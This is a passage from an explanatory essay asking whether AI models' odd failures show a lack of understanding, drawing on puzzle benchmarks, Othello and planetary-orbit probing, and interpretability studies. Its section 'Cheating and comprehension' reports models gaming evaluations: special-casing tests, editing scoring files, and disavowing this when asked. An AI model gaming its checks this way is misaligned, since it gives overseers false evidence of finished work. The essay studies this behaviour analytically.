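Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the new puzzles' demonstrations. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it solved all ten grids in 2% of puzzles, and with 24 it did so in 58%. Three demonstrations were evidently too few to rule out partial rules or shortcuts, a problem that underspecified training data also have. In both this network and Qwen, puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar patterns of activity even when their layouts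 differed. The researchers have not yet tested whether the networks use these patterns to find their answers.

### Othello boards and planetary orbits

Another approach is to look for a model of the world inside a network. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a Transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by surrounding them, without showing it the board. They then trained probes, which are small networks that try to read a chosen fact from another network's internal activity, and the probes recovered which discs stood on which squares. When the researchers altered the activity as if a disc had changed colour, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, so it was using this information to predict moves.

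Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network relies on such a model when it learns something new. They repeatedly fine-tuned each network on a small set of made-up labels that depended only on the state of the world, which in Othello means the board. A network that thinks of games in terms of boards should give the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and should usually treat different boards differently. (The word "thinks" is only shorthand for how the network generalises.)

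A Transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A Transformer that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on millions of games had not made the network generalise more according to the board. When the researchers fine-tuned another type of network to reproduce the whole board, its boards often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves, which is all that next-move prediction requires. Networks that did better on the first two measures also learned new tasks about the board better, such as judging which colour had more discs.

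The best-known part of the study concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. One depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to the correct law.

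Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that Vafa and colleagues' set-up had made the law hard to learn. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token, so the network had to learn from data which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added a little noise in training to keep errors from building up.

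They also varied how many past positions the network could see. Over a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δ*t*)² × acceleration,

and acceleration is force divided by mass. A network that sees only two positions therefore has good reason to compute the force. With two positions, a simple probe could read the force from the network almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.999). With 100 positions, the figure fell to about 0.9, but the probe could now read the shape of the orbit's ellipse at about 0.998. The second network had learned something closer to the geometry of Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. It also predicted later positions more accurately, so training had no reason to prefer Newton's law.

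This suggests that at least some Transformers can learn the law. However, Liu and colleagues simulated a single planet around a sun of fixed mass, so their networks did not have to learn how the force depends on mass. They also used probes instead of the fine-tuning test, so they did not show that a network would apply the force law to a new task. Their networks were trained only on simulated motion, and no one seems to have repeated the orbit or Othello tests on the leading general models of 2026.

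### Long puzzles and "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles whose length they could control. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river.

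On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As the puzzles neared that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room to write more. Giving them the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving ability.

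Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that Apple's test did not separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long answer. The test required models to list every move. At about ten tokens per move, a 15-disk solution needs some 330,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen instead asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they supplied it. Apple also marked models wrong for failing some river puzzles that had no solution, since six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three.

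These objections explain only part of the result. Models were already failing at ten disks, where a solution would take roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the limit. One model also failed a river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The program Lawsen asked for is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could have produced it from memory.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles. Given only solvable river puzzles, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models that could answer in stages still had trouble at about eight disks, so the output limit was not the only cause.

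Small errors that add up over many steps, as they do for agents, can also produce a sudden collapse. A model that got 99% of moves right and never corrected a mistake would finish five disks 73% of the time, eight disks 8% of the time and ten disks almost never. The Apple study is therefore better evidence that the models could not carry out a long procedure reliably than that they did not understand it. Testing people without pencil and paper would have helped to distinguish these two explanations. No one seems to have published a repeat of all four puzzles with the strongest models of 2026.

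### One model, two scores

The effect of the set-up is unusually easy to see in ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's puzzles. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best model scored 0.50% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026. In July the foundation reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5.

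On 3 September the foundation published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, or scaffold, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model has available as it works. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, while OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark.

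Both scores can be accurate, because they measure different things. Using the same harness for every company makes it fairer to compare models, while a harness fitted to one model better shows what a customer could get from it. A long game is also harder for a player who loses track of earlier moves. Someone who saw only the lower score might conclude that Astra could not work out more than a third of what the games required, when the same model did almost everything with different software around it. A failure under one set-up is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, unless the model fails in the same way under other reasonable set-ups.

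## Whether such failures show a lack of understanding

When a network fails in a way that no competent person would, many observers conclude that it never understood its task. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, call unpredictable errors and poor generalisation key signs that AI systems lack understanding. They report that AI researchers generally agreed that machines do not understand data as people do, but that language models recently ended this agreement. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% thought that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some nontrivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

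The argument from failure has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Anyone who understands a task does not fail at it in this way.
2. The machine fails at it in this way.
3. The machine therefore does not understand the task.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so a critic has to dispute a premise or ask what "understand" means in them.

### Mistakes by people who understand

People often fail at tasks they understand, as when an accountant adds up a column wrongly or a good driver misses a sign. The premise that failure shows a lack of understanding is plausible only for mistakes that understanding would prevent. A chess player who overlooks a threat may understand chess well, but one who moves a bishop like a knight has not understood how bishops move.

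Even a telling mistake is only evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength:

odds against understanding after the failure = odds before × P(failure without understanding) / P(failure with understanding)

As an invented example, suppose the odds are even that someone understands a task, and that people who don't understand it make a certain mistake 80% of the time. If people who do understand it make that mistake 5% of the time, seeing it once moves the odds to 16 to 1 against understanding. If they make it 40% of the time, the odds move only to 2 to 1 against.

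Teachers know roughly, from experience, how often people who understand a task still make a given mistake. Nobody knows this rate for networks, because researchers have no agreed set of networks that understand a task and whose mistakes they could count. Rates borrowed from people may also be badly wrong. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, point out that people who can explain a procedure can usually also carry it out, predict its results and spot errors in it, so failure at one is evidence against the other abilities. In a language model, separate internal mechanisms can support each ability, so the model can more easily have one without the others.

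The premise has exceptions among people too. Two equal lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Queloz and Beckmann also cite an experiment by Rozenblit and Keil in which people who were confident that they understood a familiar mechanism tried to explain it and found that they knew only fragments. Such cases weaken the premise, but they do not make people and machines equivalent. Someone who has measured the lines can trust the ruler over the eye, and people often repair a weak explanation with pen and paper. A fair comparison would give a model the same chance to check its work.

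### What counts as understanding

How much a failure counts against a system's understanding depends on what understanding is. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sorts the accounts used by philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists. It treats understanding as a relation between a system and a target, so a clear claim has to specify both. For example, GPT-4 with a web browser is a different system from GPT-4 alone, and English grammar is a different target from the meanings of English words.

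The table gives their two core accounts and two requirements that some people add. The last column follows from the definitions.

| Account | Understanding consists in | Evidence | Bearing of a strange failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performing well across varied cases | Tests on new and altered cases | Direct: the ability is missing or narrower than it seemed |
| Internal model | Representations that match the structure of the target | Examination of the network's activity | Indirect: the model may be missing or merely unused |
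| History (added) | A suitable causal connection to the target | How the system was trained | Slight |
| Experience (added) | Relevant feelings or sensations | No accepted measure | Slight |

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time, and gets 76% right because the formula ignores air resistance. A scientist who equates understanding with the test score will prefer the table, while one who cares about internal structure will prefer the formula because it represents how distance depends on time. A scientist who equates understanding with a broader ability will also prefer the formula, since the table has no answer for a time that nobody measured.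 Scientists could therefore agree on every fact about the programs and still disagree about which understands falling objects better.

On Mitchell and Krakauer's account, people understand through concepts, which are compact internal models of things and events that include what causes what. Astronomy moved towards this kind of understanding as it went from Ptolemy's circles upon circles to Kepler's ellipses and then Newton's gravity. Such models let people predict, imagine alternatives, test ideas by intervening and explain themselves to others. The Othello and planetary-orbit experiments therefore bear on this account more directly than any exam score does. In 2023 Mitchell and Krakauer thought that language models had shown only limited signs of these abilities, but those models were far weaker than today's.

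Other sceptics hold that understanding words requires connecting them to the world. Bender and Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained on linguistic form alone cannot learn meaning, however large it becomes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relates their view to Stevan Harnad's symbol-grounding problem of 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up every word and find only more Chinese. Likewise, a language model can use the word "tickle", though it has never felt a tickle. *Language writ large* similarly argues that these models completely lack the sensory and bodily contact through which people connect words to things.

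The objection that training on text cannot supply meaning would apply equally to a model that never made a mistake, so strange errors do little to support it. Its opponents dispute what kind of connection between words and the world is required. Chen and colleagues describe the reply that a model's word "Napoleon" can refer to Napoleon because the model learned it from people in a chain of speakers leading back to him, which is also how living people refer to him. Critics answer that the model also needs sensory contact with the world or an intention to communicate.

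*Symbols and grounding in large language models* (2023) defends language models against the charge that they lack grounding and argues that they can serve as plausible models of how people understand language. Many leading models now train on images and sound as well as text, so the premise that models learn from form alone fits them less well. *Will multimodal large language models ever achieve deep understanding of the world?* still assumes that combining these kinds of data yields only a shallow understanding.

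### One rule for the successes and the failures

Sceptics have a stronger argument that combines a model's successes with its failures. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads an argument and chooses the statement consistent with it. In one example, the argument is that felons should be able to vote, and that someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The model must choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT came close to human accuracy on the test. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right answer, and when they altered the data to remove this pattern, BERT did no better than guessing.

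The hypothesis that BERT followed a rule about the word "not" explains both its high score and the collapse, whereas the hypothesis that it understood arguments leaves the collapse to be explained separately. The same reasoning persuaded Pfungst that Clever Hans was watching people instead of doing sums. The argument is strong because the proposed rule predicts where the failure will occur before anyone tests for it.

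Mitchell and Krakauer extend the point to large language models, which can encode so many correlations that any test might contain patterns that let them score near-perfectly without humanlike understanding. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* also describes "approximate retrieval", Subbarao Kambhampati's term for piecing together an answer from similar material in the training data. By doing this, a model could pass a test whose exact questions it had never seen.

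At this point the sceptical argument becomes harder to test. With BERT, the researchers identified the rule, removed the cue and found that the score fell. Someone who attributes every success to some unnamed correlation makes no such prediction, so no result could count against the claim. It would also be strange to call a correlation a shortcut if it kept working in every new situation. Mitchell and Krakauer themselves ask whether it would still make sense to call such correlations "spurious" if they produced abilities equivalent to human understanding.

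Finding a crude rule inside a network does not settle whether the network understands its task either. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of connections estimates that the answer is near 92, and another works out that it ends in 5. Neither is a method of addition on its own, but together they give 95. They will give the right answer whenever the estimate is less than five away from it, because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. Queloz and Beckmann call it a fallacy to infer a lack of understanding from the presence of a heuristic, because the heuristic may be part of a reliable procedure. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, likewise warn that one mechanism can be sufficient for a visual task without being necessary, so a network that solves the task differently from a person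 is not necessarily relying on a shortcut.

### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can sometimes check which rule a network follows. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three levels of understanding by what a network contains.

- **Concepts.** The network represents many descriptions of one thing in a common way. Claude 3 Sonnet had a pattern of activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in different languages and in pictures. When researchers amplified it far beyond its normal range, the model declared that it was the bridge.
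- **Facts.** The network connects its concepts as the world does, for example by linking Michael Jordan to basketball.
- **Principles.** A compact procedure replaces a list of memorised facts. One small network learned to add numbers that wrap round at a limit, as hours do on a clock, by treating each number as an angle and adding the angles.

Their later paper gives a case closer to practical use. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the symptoms of a woman 30 weeks pregnant, including high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances", a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The symptoms had activated a representation of pre-eclampsia, which activated its other symptoms, so the model had not simply associated the words in the question with the answer. When the researchers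 suppressed that representation, its answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder that the model had also represented.

This is much better evidence than a correct answer alone, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the answer changed as the medical facts would predict. But it covers only one diagnosis, and the method only approximates the network's calculations. A procedure that works across many subjects would support a wider claim, and Llama-3.1-8B appears to have one for addition. To find the month eight months after June, it adds 8 and 6 using a group of 28 neurons that also handles ordinary sums, then converts 14 into February.

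### Ability that a test does not show

Such evidence also bears on whether the machine really failed at the task. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what someone can do under suitable conditions, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* gives the extreme example of a person who cannot read a page because their view is blocked, but who has not lost the ability to read. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines and asked when their strange errors reveal a deep difference from people and when the errors are only superficial. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites later work by Hu and Frank showing that the incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities. A limit on answer length did this for some of the long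 Tower of Hanoi puzzles.

Human performance needs to be assessed with the same care. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean judging machines against an inflated view of human competence. Several of the tests described earlier, including the arithmetic problems with irrelevant clauses, had no human results for comparison.

The claim that a network had an ability but something got in its way is credible only if removing the obstacle produces success, or if other evidence shows the ability inside the network. Without this requirement, someone could use the distinction to excuse any failure. Queloz and Beckmann describe four ways in which a model can have a sound procedure and still not produce a right answer: the procedure may not activate, it may work from a wrong reading of the case, less reliable mechanisms may outweigh it, or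 the model may have too little room for intermediate steps. In one experiment on balancing brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, so the models had a working procedure even while they failed almost every time.

Their most interesting case is a small Transformer that Vafa and colleagues built to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. Its turns were nearly always legal, but its routes sometimes implied streets that could not exist, and it did badly when forced into frequent detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded in 2024 that it was very far from having recovered the city's street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later found an accurate map in the network's activity and traced the errors to a faulty mechanism for locating the taxi on that map. If they are right, Vafa and colleagues misdiagnosed a real failure. The re-analysis is forthcoming,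 and two of the philosophers who rely on it helped write it, so independent confirmation would make it more persuasive.

Information inside a network counts as understanding only if the network can use it. Keller and Eisenmann describe a simple classifier that identified the truth of clear-cut statements from the middle layers of Llama-3-8B with 94% accuracy. They infer that a model can give a false answer even when its earlier layers have encoded the truth. But a classifier can also find information that does not affect the model's answers. Chen and colleagues argue similarly that we would hesitate to say someone understood Newton's law if they commonly misapplied it, even if a brain scan showed that they had it stored.

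### Shortcuts, hidden patterns and varying answers

If a network uses a shortcut, that is good evidence that the intended concept did not control its answer. It takes a further experiment to tell whether the network had the concept at all. For example, refitting the last layer of the bird classifiers showed that they already represented the bird.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner argued that some of the features adversarial images exploit may be real patterns that people miss, and the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues supports this. A network that relies on such a pattern has learned something true about images. If its task was to apply the word "dog" as people do, it has still failed, but the failure shows that it sorts pictures by a different standard and is weaker evidence about whether it has grasped anything. This defence does not cover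 Nakkiran's attacks, which carried almost no useful information.

The defeats of the Go program KataGo can't be explained as disagreements with human labels, because the rules of Go determine whether a ring of stones can escape capture. KataGo misjudged this in positions that amateurs could judge correctly, so its defeats are better evidence of a gap in understanding than most adversarial photographs are. The gap is narrow, though, since KataGo easily beats the same amateurs in ordinary games.

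Variation between runs usually suggests that a model has an ability but uses it unreliably. Suppose a question has a thousand possible answers and a model gets it right in 60 of 100 attempts. Guessing would succeed about once in a thousand attempts, so something in the model finds the answer, but it does not always determine the output.

Yet repeated success does not show how a model gets the right answer. It might apply the intended rule in some runs and a shortcut in others, and both could give the right answer on easy cases. The models that solved ConceptARC puzzles often stated a different kind of rule when asked again. Variation between runs is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks understanding, but its successes are also weak evidence of understanding until someone tests it on cases where the rule and the shortcut give different answers.

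### Cheating and comprehension

A model that hacks its reward seems to understand the request but pursue something else, much as an employee who exploits a loophole in a bonus scheme may understand what the employer wanted. A model that special-cases a test or edits a scoring file has usually worked out in some detail how the check operates, and METR found that models disavowed such behaviour when asked.

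The disavowal is weaker evidence than it looks, because stating an intention correctly may be a shallow skill. GPT-4o could explain a rhyme scheme and then break it. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of carrying the one, but it had calculated the sum quite differently. In both cases, the model did not follow the principle it stated, and the same may be true when models disavow cheating.

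Judging whether a model understood a task requires evidence from its actions. If a model can tell the intended solution from the hack, changing its instructions should change which one it produces. Stricter instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short exercises with contradictory tests. It could hardly have changed its behaviour so selectively without recognising that the tests conflicted with the specification. When Thaman closed off the exploits in his tasks, models completed almost as many tasks as before, so they could mostly do the work honestly. The failures in these tasks seem to come mainly from what the models aimed at rather than from a lack of understanding.

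The same instructions made much less difference to GPT-5's cheating on larger software repairs. It may have missed more of the contradictions in longer code, or noticed them and carried on. To tell which, researchers could give the model another programmer's solution to the same task and ask whether it meets the specification. If the model reliably identified hacks in such solutions but still wrote one itself, poor comprehension would be an unlikely explanation. The unfinished programs in SpecBench may simply reflect a lack of skill.

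Goal misgeneralisation is even weaker evidence about what a network understands. The CoinRun agent could have misunderstood its task only if someone had conveyed the task to it, and its training never did.

### Understanding by degrees

Much of this evidence is hard to reconcile with a yes-or-no answer. Keller and Eisenmann object to inferring from particular failures that a system lacks an ability. They argue that this treats cognition as something a system either has at a human level or lacks entirely, whereas abilities such as tracking other people's beliefs vary even among humans. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) similarly rejects the assumption that language, meaning and understanding are each a single, uniform thing. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from embodied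 human experience, and denies that current models have the human kind of understanding.

Understanding can come in degrees on each of the accounts that Chen and colleagues describe. An internal model is deeper if its principles are more basic. Newton's laws, for example, are deeper than Kepler's because Kepler's follow from them. An ability is greater if it covers more kinds of cases. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes that neural networks often have real understanding, but that it is "fractured" into parts that are rarely fully general.

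Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the model's procedures are, and hold is how reliably they control its answers. Suppose one model has a general rule that takes effect in 70% of attempts, and another has a narrow rule that always takes effect but covers only 70% of cases. If each fails whenever its rule does not apply, both score 70%. Queloz and Beckmann think it is hard to tell such models apart by behaviour alone. Repeated runs would distinguish them if the first model failed on different cases each time, because the second would always fail on the same ones. If the first model's failures were also the same in every run, researchers would have to look inside the network.

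The graded view makes the word "understand" much less useful, because people rely on the word to predict what someone will do in a new case. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. The model's score of 95% on a medical test is little help to her with this patient, and she can't check how it did on similar cases, because which cases are similar depends on the disease she is trying to identify. Telling her that the model understands medicine to a certain degree, within a certain range, helps only if she can tell whether her patient falls within that range.

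If defenders of a claim about understanding narrow its range after every failure, the claim becomes impossible to refute, and "understands" means only "passed these tests". By that standard, the program with the table of measurements would fully understand falling objects at the times in its table. A claim about understanding has content only if its defenders state, before the next test, a range wider than the cases already tested. Someone who had claimed that KataGo understood the capture of groups in Go would then have to accept the cyclic attack as evidence against the claim, even though the program still played ordinary games better than any person.
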